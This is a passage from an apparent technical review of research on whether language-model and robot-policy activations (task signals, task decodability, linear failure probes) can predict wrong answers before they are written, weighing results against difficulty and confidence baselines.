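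The correlation in 14 of 17 tasks is even further from a prediction about single prompts, because each data point is an average over all prompts with the same number of examples. Suppose a model gets 40% of prompts right with one example and 80% with ten, and the signal is always stronger with ten but is unrelated to success among prompts with the same number of examples. Average signal and average accuracy would still rise together. On an even mixture of the two kinds of prompt, the signal would predict success with an AUROC of 0.71, but an operator could do just as well by counting the examples. If every prompt had ten examples, the AUROC would be 0.5. Yang and colleagues' data may well contain a relation within each group, but a plot of averages can't show it.

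Comparisons between models have the same limitation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) examines how activations rotate from layer to layer when a model follows an instruction, for example to lie. It finds a weaker, noisier pattern in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which follows the lying instruction less reliably than other models do. This difference might help someone choose a model, but it doesn't show which of the model's answers to distrust.

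### Repairing failures by strengthening the signal

A weak signal could be a by-product of whatever caused the failure. To test whether it contributes to the failure, Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had got wrong and replaced the output of each lexical task head with its average output on correct prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor $\lambda$:

$$a_{\ell j}\;\leftarrow\;\lambda\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

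As $\lambda$ increased, the model began to answer some of these prompts correctly. The paper also examines what it calls retrieval heads, whose outputs translate into possible answers rather than the name of the task. For Japan, these heads can extract "Tokyo", but also "Japanese" or "kimonos". With a stronger task signal, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. This suggests that the lexical task heads narrow down which fact about Japan the retrieval heads extract.

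These prompts were chosen because the model had failed them, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Some of the repairs might therefore have come from any disturbance to the model. A related experiment makes this less likely. Yang and colleagues inserted saved head outputs into prompts that gave only the country's name. Outputs saved from capital-city prompts raised accuracy, whether those prompts used examples or instructions. Outputs saved from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect, although the two tasks share some heads.

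The lexical task heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. For three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, the range was 12% to 50%. A monitor of these heads should therefore work better on some tasks than on others. For tasks at the low end, most of what determines accuracy is elsewhere in the model.

Too strong a signal can also make a model fail. In a test on 164 programming problems, Yang and colleagues gave the model the opening of a JavaScript function and scaled up its "Python" heads. With a small factor, the model kept writing JavaScript. A moderate factor made it switch to Python 90% of the time, and a factor of 10 made it repeat the word "Python" over and over. An alarm triggered only by a weak signal would have missed that last failure. No one has shown that a model reaches such extremes without intervention,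 but Qi and colleagues found a milder problem of the same kind in ordinary use.

Qi and colleagues took five harmless constraints from each model's own successful answer to a problem and added them to that problem, so the model could satisfy all five by repeating its answer. Of the problems they had previously solved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 85% of the multi-step questions, and GLM-Z1-32B solved 38% of the coding problems. Longer prompts don't explain the whole loss, because six models still solved 93% to 98% of mathematics problems that were lengthened to the same extent without added constraints. In some failures the reasoning went wrong, while in others the model found the right solution but left out part of the required output. Failed answers in this study showed more attention to the constraints, so an alarm based on attention to instructions would have to flag high readings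 as well as low ones.

### The Bluesmobile

When Yang and colleagues asked for the producer of the Bluesmobile, the Dodge in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes answered with the name of the film instead of "Dodge". They attribute such errors to a task signal too weak to overcome free association. A monitor for weak task signals might detect these failures.

The model also failed on "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", but for a different reason. Hwasong-6 is a missile, so "North Korea" could be either its producer or its country. The first example rules out the country reading, since Apple is not a country, yet the model answered "America". Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the misleading pair with prompts that used clearer pairs, such as "Gmail: Google", and asked about the same products. The misleading prompts activated fewer heads for the producer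 task, and activated them less strongly, while the heads for the country task became more active. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the competing task diluting the signal for the intended one.

A monitor that recorded only how strongly the model represented some task might have found nothing wrong here. It needs to measure the intended task against its rivals, for instance with the margin

$$M_t=S_t-\max_{k\neq t}S_k$$

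where $S_t$ is the signal strength for the intended task $t$ and $S_k$ is the strength for a rival task $k$. The robot monitor of Srivastava and Aqlan makes this kind of comparison with log-probabilities. In both cases someone has to know the intended task and list its rivals in advance. For the Bluesmobile the rival is easy to guess afterwards, but a general-purpose assistant could confuse its task with countless others.

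Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that doesn't depend on stored facts. The model saw pairs of numbers and had to pick the even one. With examples that fit only this rule, it was right 94% of the time. When the even number also came first in every example, accuracy fell to 0%, and heads associated with the word "first" became more active. Whether these answers are wrong is debatable, because "pick the first number" fits the ambiguous examples equally well. The signal accurately reflected the model's interpretation, but whether that interpretation counts as a failure depends on what the user had in mind, which can't be read from the model's activations.

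Competition is much stronger in some robot policies. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which predict both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. They placed the robots in familiar scenes but told them to do a different task from the one they had practised there. One model, OpenWAM, followed the new instruction in 5.1% of runs and carried out the old task in 80.9%.

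To measure the instruction's part in the activations, Ji and colleagues ran the same scene with two instructions, one naming object A and the other object B. Let $\Delta_A$ be the activation at A minus the activation at B when the instruction names A, and let $\Delta_B$ be the same difference when it names B. Then

$$I=\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2},\qquad U=\frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B}{2}$$

Anything that doesn't depend on the instruction cancels out of $I$, which leaves the instruction signal. $U$ contains the preference learned in training and any difference in how the two objects look. At one layer of OpenWAM, the average $I$ had a length of 3.4 and the average $U$ a length of 26.1. Multiplying $I$ by 32 and adding it to the activations at the requested object raised success on picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%, with no further training. Shifting the learned preference toward the requested object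 worked almost as well (50.8%). Both results support the idea that the instruction and the learned preference compete to control the model's behavior.

A model could still fail this way when a decoder gives a high reading. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) finds that robot policies can encode the requested target in a form a linear probe can read, even though the instruction has little effect on the robot's movements. The same gap exists in language-model agents, although researchers there measured what the model represents about its situation rather than its task. According to *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), reasoning brings an agent's actions closer to its decoded beliefs even as those beliefs become less precise. A monitor that treated a more precise internal representation as a sign of better behaviour would wrongly predict that reasoning makes the agent behave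 worse.

### Task decodability

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) measures the signal by how easily an outside classifier can distinguish tasks using the model's activations, rather than by the number of active heads. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two families of six tasks. In one family, the model had to find the first word of a given class, such as a noun, in a sentence. In the other, it had to combine two binary numbers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR. The inputs within a family look alike, so a classifier can't identify the task from the input alone. Each family also had a "null" task with random answers.

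For each task they saved the activations just before the answer on 100 prompts. They then classified each activation by majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours, leaving out the activation itself. Task decodability is the share that this vote gets right:

$$\text{TD}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(h,z)\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1[\hat z(h)=z]$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of saved activations, $z$ is the true task and $\hat z(h)$ is the task chosen by the vote. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy. AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct clusters, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the null task and had low accuracy. Han and colleagues found the same correlation in a larger Llama model, three Gemma models and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during OLMo-7B's training.

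They also inserted average activations into the model, as Yang and colleagues did with individual heads. For tasks that were easy to decode, activations for the right task improved performance by up to 14%, and activations for the null task reduced it by up to 15%. For tasks that overlapped with the null task, the changes were about 2% and 6%, respectively.

These correlations again compare whole tasks, and a score of 0.68 summarises hundreds of prompts rather than any single one. A monitor could score each prompt by the share of its ten neighbours that belong to the intended task, but Han and colleagues did not test whether this predicts which answers are wrong. The score also depends on which tasks are compared, and they acknowledge that it is informative only if the alternatives are similar enough to be confusing. Adding a near-duplicate task would lower the score even if the model stayed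 the same.

### Identifying the task and carrying it out

Han and colleagues describe answering from examples as a process in two stages. The model first infers the task $z$ from the examples $\mathcal D$ and then applies a procedure suited to it:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid\mathcal D)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the answer. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), experiments on models trained to predict sequences support this account. In one class of these models, the task vector carried the probabilities of the possible tasks, and the model's prediction depended on those probabilities. A competing task is then one that has taken over part of the probability.

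In these terms, the model can fail by putting too much probability on the wrong task or by carrying out the right one badly. Only the first kind of failure affects the task signal.

Han and colleagues have data that separate the two. They retrained the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B in one condition and the last ten in another. In a third, they left the model unchanged and gave it a prompt with a stronger cue to the task. The table gives averages over each family.

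| Condition | Decodability, word classes | Accuracy, word classes | Decodability, logic | Accuracy, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers retrained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers retrained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Stronger prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

The stronger prompt made word-class tasks almost perfectly decodable, yet the model still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. These figures put a limit on how much an alarm could achieve. Let $q$ be the share of prompts on which the model identifies the task, and $a$ its accuracy on those prompts. If every misidentified task leads to failure, a monitor that detects all of them catches

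$$\frac{1-q}{1-qa}$$

of the failures. Taking decodability as an estimate of $q$ gives $0.03/0.656$, or about 5%. The other 95% of failures would occur while the task signal looked normal.

Retraining the last ten layers causes the opposite problem on the logic tasks. Accuracy rose by 40 points, but decodability stayed at 0.43 because Han and colleagues measured it at an earlier layer. An alarm that went off whenever the classifier chose the wrong task would go off on 57% of prompts, but only 34% of answers were wrong. At least 23% of all prompts would therefore raise a false alarm, which is more than a third of those answered correctly. The later layers had evidently learned to use information that the nearest-neighbour vote could not detect, so failure to decode a task is weak evidence that the model has misidentified it.

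Sometimes a model doesn't need to distinguish between tasks. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on several kinds of regression problem, and it learned three of them well even though their representations overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time indicated that the model used the same procedure for all three. Low decodability didn't hurt performance on these tasks because confusing them didn't change the answer.

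In Ji and colleagues' robot experiments, a model could reach the right object and still fail the task. With the amplified instruction signal, OpenWAM moved the gripper to the right object in 80.0% of runs but completed the task in only 53.0%. Strengthening the signal can also make execution worse. After extra training to make the requested target easier to decode, another model, LingBot-VA, brought objects to the right destination slightly more often, but the share of runs with a valid grasp fell from 95.2% to 64.4%.

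To find out how many failures a task-signal monitor could catch, an evaluator has to separate cases where the model does the wrong task from cases where it does the right task but gets the answer wrong. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) does this simply, by scoring both whether an answer is correct and whether it is the right type of answer for the instruction. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is wrong but the right type, while "Australian dollar" is the wrong type. The method misses confusions between tasks with the same type of answer, such as AND and OR. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives each model the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an unusual one. A model that gives the usual answer both times has ignored the unusual instruction. An evaluator would learn more about the task signal from a monitor's hit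 rate on these cases than from its hit rate on all errors.

### A direction for followed instructions

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this on individual prompts in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* They looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates prompts where the model goes on to follow the instructions from prompts where it violates them. An instruction here is a constraint on a piece of writing, such as a word the answer must contain, and the task is what to write about. Because the labels record whether the model followed the instructions, the resulting classifier is a failure probe rather than a task decoder.

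The probe reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks it had not seen in training, using activations from before the model had written anything. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, it would catch roughly 35% to 65% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On types of instruction it had not seen, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56, and at the same false-alarm rate it would catch about 14% of violations at best, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. The probe had apparently learned signs of violations that are specific to particular constraints, so it would be of little use in a deployed system whose users invent new constraints every day.

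Moving activations along the direction made models follow instructions 2 to 6 percentage points more often, without lowering the quality of their answers. Random changes of the same kind helped less, so the direction has some influence on behaviour, although a small one. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, also improved compliance by strengthening a signal, but they computed a separate vector for each instruction from the difference between activations with and without it. If each instruction needs its own vector, it is less surprising that a single direction failed to carry over from one type of instruction to another.

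Heo and colleagues also examined what the direction represents, and found that it depends more on how a prompt is phrased than on how difficult the task or the instruction is. That agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that rewording a request changes the strength of the task signal. It also suggests that a user could respond to an alarm by rephrasing the request and trying again before handing the case to a person. But a probe that responds mainly to phrasing will miss failures on clearly worded requests that are too hard for the model. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, a companion study by Heo and colleagues (2025), found that internal states were somewhat better than other methods at estimating whether a model had followed its instructions, but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

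## Can activations show that an answer will be wrong before it is written?

Often they can. A small classifier that reads a model's activations at the end of a question, before the model starts to answer, usually gives higher error scores to questions the model will get wrong than to those it will get right. On mathematics and code, its AUROC is usually between 0.65 and 0.9. Researchers disagree about what the classifier detects. It may detect an internal signal of correctness that appears nowhere else, or it may detect the question's difficulty and the model's uncertainty, which an observer can estimate more easily without the activations.

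All of these classifiers are failure probes. None of the studies measured how strongly the model represented its task, so they provide only indirect evidence about the task signal.

### Predicting from the question alone

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can learn to predict, from the question alone, whether they know the answer, but they used proprietary models and did not release their code. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to recognise false statements. Their classifiers judged existing statements rather than predicting from a question whether the answer would be wrong.

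Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether activations can predict a wrong answer before it is written, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions, saved the residual stream at the question's last token, and graded the answers. Their probe projects each new activation onto the difference between the average activations before right and wrong answers, much as a projection between two tasks can measure task-signal strength. A probe fitted on 2,560 questions did as well as one fitted on 48,540.

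An outside classifier, trained for comparison, saw only the question's text, as a vector from a separate OpenAI model. On new trivia questions it did slightly better than the probe. On other factual questions the probe did better than any other method, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.18 higher for naming a city's country and 0.10 to 0.22 higher for giving a person's year of birth. The activations evidently contain information about what the particular model knows, and this information carries over to new topics better than patterns in the wording do.

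The trivia probe failed on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where its AUROC stayed near 0.5 no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. The probe had its largest lead over the other methods on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", so the presence of numbers doesn't explain the failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions in the activations.

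Results on mathematics problems fit that suggestion. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to activations from the last few tokens of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of problems. A classifier based on word counts from the question reached 0.64, and the question's length alone reached 0.61.

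They also compared difficulty for people with difficulty for the model, using about 4,000 competition problems that students had attempted. Probes ranked the problems more accurately by how hard the students had found them (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than by how often the model succeeded (0.40 to 0.64). But a probe trained on the model's own record predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did, so the two kinds of difficulty are not interchangeable.

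*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe predicting whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve a programming task. The test used 444 tasks, 40% of which the model solved at the first attempt. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the probe's predictions might have depended only on prompt length. To check, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what remained. Its AUROC was still 0.842, compared with 0.657 for length alone.

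Length is a weak control, however, and Di Cicco did not compare the probe with the tasks' difficulty labels or with the model's confidence in its output. Lugoloobi and colleagues used problems from the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and found the word-counting classifier to be a much stronger baseline. For the three models that failed most often, it scored 0.83 to 0.86, against 0.81 to 0.91 for linear probes. Di Cicco's model also had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so some of its failures may be programs that were too long to finish. A probe could identify those tasks without detecting whether the code would be right.

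### Longer reasoning

Current models often reason at length before they answer, so more computation happens after a probe has made its prediction from the question's activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how this affects probe predictions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. They counted a question as solved if the most common of the model's five answers was right.

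| Reasoning effort | Questions solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe's AUROC falls by 0.14 as reasoning grows longer. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 42% of failures at low reasoning effort and 22% at high effort. Because failures also become rarer, the share of alarms that are correct would drop from about 40% to 16%.

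Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the fall to the form of the signal, concluding that the information is still present but no longer lies along one direction. They base this on a non-linear probe, a small neural network, that recovered most of the loss at high effort. The evidence is weak. At medium effort, the non-linear probe did slightly worse than the linear one. At high effort, its rank correlation with the model's success rate on competition problems fell to 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe.

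A simpler explanation is that the outcome depends increasingly on steps the model has not yet taken. The classifier that only counts words lost 0.10 of AUROC over the same range, although the questions' wording had not changed. This suggests that the question becomes less predictive of the outcome, whether a classifier uses its words or the model's activations.

### Watching the reasoning

A monitor could read activations after the model has begun to reason. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried this in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.608 at the 150th token. On another layer, probes at nine positions between the 50th and 300th tokens had AUROCs from 0.561 to 0.615.

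These probes predicted whether the model would finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens, not whether its answer would be right. The two outcomes usually match. The model answered correctly in 90.3% of the runs it finished and 6.6% of those it didn't. A reliable prediction at token 150 could therefore avoid wasting thousands of tokens.

But 0.608 is close to chance, and the procedure inflates it. Oladri and colleagues picked the best of 28 layers on the same problems they used to compute the score. They also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. With 40 problems in each test group, that step alone would raise a useless probe's score to about 0.53 if they applied it to the average across groups, or about 0.58 if they applied it to each group separately.

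Problem difficulty is a better predictor of failure. An AIME paper has 15 problems, and the last five are generally the hardest. In an earlier run of the same experiment, the last five accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished attempts but only 18 of the 113 finished ones. A monitor that used only whether a problem was among the last five would have an AUROC of 0.66. For a new problem, a fairer baseline is a classifier that uses seven surface features, such as repetition and uncertainty about the next token. The activation probes beat this classifier at eight of the nine positions, with an average lead of 0.035 across all nine (p = 0.063).

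Predictions of failure improve by the end of the reasoning, whether they use activations or only the visible text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. At the last step of reasoning, their probe scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the visible text, including how often the model checked itself or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had decided in advance would count as meaningful.

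They then asked which failures the probe catches. They restarted the model several times from many points in each failed piece of reasoning and counted how often it still reached the right answer. On some problems it hardly ever succeeded, even when restarted from the beginning. On others it could still succeed right up to the end, so another attempt might well have worked. On the rest, it had a chance until one particular step and almost none after it.

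The probe raised an alarm when it predicted a chance of success below 50%. It missed 81% of the larger model's failures that depended on a single step, and 47% of those that another attempt could have saved. It missed the hopeless problems about as often as the single-step failures. The threshold partly explains these misses, since most answers in the data were right and a calibrated probe seldom predicts a chance below 50%. More surprisingly, a second probe on the same activations reversed the order and gave the single-step failures the worse scores. It was trained on the restarts rather than on final answers, and its training differed in several other details. The failures a probe misses therefore depend on how it was trained as well as on what the activations contain.

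An operator would most like to know when an answer is going wrong. Subhnil and colleagues found no single probe that located the decisive step better than a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the reasoning alone.

Probes score higher when they read a result the model has already written. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trains a classifier at the points in the reasoning where a tentative answer appears, and it scores above 0.9. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (2026) checks individual steps with probes of fewer than 10 million parameters, which match specialised checking models up to 810 times larger. A system can use such probes to decide when to stop or start again, but they check existing work and don't predict whether an answer will be wrong before it is written.

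It is easy to mistake activations read after a model has stated its answer for activations read before. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first read activations just before the line marked "final answer" and described the result as strictly pre-answer. A later audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line.

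### Hard questions and failing attempts

A probe on a model's activations could often predict wrong answers just by detecting which questions are hard, without detecting anything about how the model is working through them. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows that most published tests can't distinguish a probe that detects only difficulty from one that tracks the model's own work.

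Of the pairs of failures and successes that the AUROC compares, some come from two attempts at the same problem and the rest from different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share that come from the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for both attempts in a within-problem pair, so its $\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}$ is exactly 0.5. Studies usually run the model only once on each problem, which means $\lambda$ is zero and the overall AUROC includes no within-problem pairs. Even a high overall AUROC could then result from differences in problem difficulty alone.

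Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct. For each of 192,315 published answers by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems, the prediction was based on the model's success in its other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt. This predictor uses neither the question nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873, well inside the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in papers on probes. On graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each, its AUROC was 0.917.

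Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first four tokens of reasoning, using 128 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted 256 times each. On a sample of eight attempts per problem, the probe scored 0.849, close to the published figure. Each failure in that sample can be paired with at most seven successes on the same problem but with hundreds on other problems, so $\lambda$ is around 1% and within-problem accuracy hardly affects the total. The same probe scored 0.496 when measured within problems, on the 22 that had enough failures and successes.

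Early activations carry some information about whether an attempt will fail. A probe trained after removing each problem's average activation reached an AUROC of 0.556 at the 32nd token. In three of the 22 problems, failed and successful attempts were easy to tell apart within four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failed attempts were far shorter because the model had answered without reasoning. Bulut's own experiment with two smaller models found no clear gain from early activations over facts about the question (0.85 against 0.83), but it was too small to rule out a moderate gain.

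A warning that reflects a problem's difficulty can still be correct, because a model is more likely to fail on problems that are hard for it. A probe can estimate that difficulty before the model's first attempt, whereas Bulut's predictor needs at least one other graded attempt. If the warning does reflect difficulty, running the same model again will usually fail too, so it makes more sense to pass the question to a stronger model.

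A model given the same prompt twice computes the same activations at the prompt's last token, so no measurement taken there, including the task signal, can predict which of two attempts will fail. Such a measurement can only rank questions and phrasings by how likely they are to lead to failure. To detect that a particular attempt is going wrong, a monitor has to measure the signal while the model writes.

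### Controlling for confidence

A language model's last step is to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The highest probability is a simple measure of output confidence, and recording it takes almost no extra compute. If a probe's output mostly duplicates this measure, there is little reason to read activations. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests for this overlap with partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third.

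Carmichael's models predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles. The partial correlation measures how closely the probe's score tracks a model's loss after accounting for output confidence. The loss is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The calculation first replaces every value with its rank. It then fits one line to predict the probe score's rank from the output confidence's rank, and another to predict the loss's rank in the same way. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts the lines fail to predict. If the probe only repeated the output confidence, its residuals would be noise and the partial correlation would be close to zero.

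With one control variable there is a shortcut. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between probe and loss, $r_{xz}$ that between probe and control, and $r_{yz}$ that between loss and control, then

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe correlates at 0.5 with the loss and at 0.6 with low confidence, and low confidence correlates at 0.7 with the loss. The numerator is $0.5-0.42=0.08$ and the denominator is about 0.57, so the partial correlation is only 0.14. Despite its 0.5 correlation with the loss, the probe adds little to what low confidence already predicts.

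Carmichael controls for the length of the activation vector as well as for confidence. With these controls, the correlation in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44%. Across 14 models from six families, the average drop was 60.3% and the largest was 75.8%. So on average, more than half of the signal these probes detected was already available in the output. Also controlling for the output's entropy, which reflects the whole spread of probabilities, lowered GPT-2's correlation to 0.211. A small network trained on the final layer to predict the loss accounted for about half of the 0.289, leaving 0.140 that none of the output-side measures explained.

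The same method could show whether a failure probe measures the task signal. A researcher would add task-signal strength to the control variables and measure how much the probe's correlation with failure fell. None of these studies included this test.

### Models that keep no usable residue

In some models, the signal almost disappears after the controls are applied. The clearest comparison uses Pythia, a family of open models that share their training text and most of their training procedure but differ in size and shape. Six Pythia models had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38, but the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer had about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the minimum for detection. Size does not explain the difference, because those three ranged from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter model with a different shape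 kept its signal. Probing other layers or using non-linear probes did not recover the signal.

These models had the signal early in training but later lost it. After the first half-billion tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a partial correlation of 0.297, close to the 1-billion-parameter model's 0.315. By the end of training, the correlations had fallen to 0.106 and 0.246, respectively, even though the larger model now predicted text better than the smaller one. A model can therefore become harder to monitor in this way as its abilities improve.

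Outside Pythia, the partial correlation also fell below the floor in Llama 3.2 3B (0.091) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.093), but not in Llama 3.2 1B (0.286). Mistral 7B has the same width and the same number of layers and heads as Llama 3.1 8B, but its partial correlation is 0.313. Despite the paper's title, shape alone therefore doesn't determine the partial correlation, and the training recipe must also affect it. In Pythia, depth and number of heads changed together, so nobody knows which of them matters.

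It is uncertain whether these gaps extend to answers, because assigning low probability to the next word of an encyclopedia is different from giving a wrong answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe for factual correctness worked on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested. A team planning to monitor a model should test the probe on that model and on the kinds of errors the team cares about.

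### One error in eight

Carmichael also measured how many errors a probe catches that a confidence monitor misses, with each flagging the 20% of cases with the highest suspicion scores. The study applied probes trained on Wikipedia text, unchanged, to three sets of questions (general reading, medicine and common misconceptions) with three models. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, the probe alone flagged 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

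Flagging cases at random produces a similar figure. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, randomly flagging 20% of cases would catch 20% of the other 65%, or 13% of the total. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Carmichael calculates that random flagging would catch 13.0% of the errors, and the probe caught 14.9%. For the two larger Llama models, the probe still caught about 12%, even though there was almost no residue. When 10% of cases were flagged, the probe's advantage was somewhat larger, at 10.8% against 8.1% for chance. There is no chance figure for the question sets, so it is unclear how much of the one in eight caught there is better than chance.

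Running both monitors also means more interruptions. Two monitors that each flag 20% of cases can together flag up to 40%, and a confidence monitor allowed to flag 40% would catch more errors by itself. The probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 on fluent falsehoods, where a warning would be most valuable because nothing in the wording looks wrong.

### Entropy of the first token

The strongest cheap rival to a question-only probe is available at the same moment. When a model has read the question, it computes a probability $p(v)$ for every token $v$ that could begin its answer. The entropy of these probabilities,

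$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

is near zero if one token dominates and large if many are about equally likely.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a probe with this entropy on 4,000 questions about little-known facts. They used three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which could reply "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer to every question and five more generated with some randomness. Sadeghi and Becker counted a correct answer as reachable if any of the six was right.

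The probe predicted whether a correct answer was reachable better than entropy did in all three models when abstentions were included, but only in Llama and Gemma when the comparison was limited to wrong answers. Some of its success may come from detecting questions the models would decline to answer, since abstentions made up 68% to 92% of its training cases without a correct answer. Only 33 to 71 wrong answers per model had a reachable alternative.

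Sadeghi and Becker also divided the errors that had no correct alternative. They called an error confident if at least four of the five further answers repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did. Here the probe did no better than entropy in any model. It flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, so, like measures based on the output, it is less likely to alert an operator to a confident error.

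### Is there a separate signal of correctness?

Kirin's experiment applies the controls for confidence and difficulty to one probe. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions about whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The probe read activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers in which an automatic check found no conclusion within those tokens. A second set contained only harder questions.

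| Questions | Baseline | Baseline alone | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

The probe looks much better than token confidence, but the activations add only 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) once the baseline includes six facts about the question, such as prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required. This baseline is somewhat too strong, because one of the six facts is which option is correct, and a real monitor would not have that information.

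Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, as Bulut's argument requires. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the confidence and question features. Difficulty can't explain this result, since both answers in a pair are to the same question. The probe seems to have detected haste, because it succeeded mainly in pairs where the model went on to commit to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one.

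The haste was also detectable from the text, though, since a simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. On 2,000 school mathematics problems, the probe's within-question score was 53%, indistinguishable from chance, and a second version of the model also gave no clear result.

The evidence for a distinct signal comes from these within-question pairs and from the signal that remains after Carmichael's output controls. Both effects are real but small, and the pairs show that the information is present early, not that only activations contain it. Difficulty and confidence account for most of the high AUROCs in this literature, including those from studies that measured neither. Unless a study reports a within-question comparison or a strong baseline built from the question and the output, it is safer to assume that its probe mainly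 detects difficulty and confidence.

### Agreement among sampled answers

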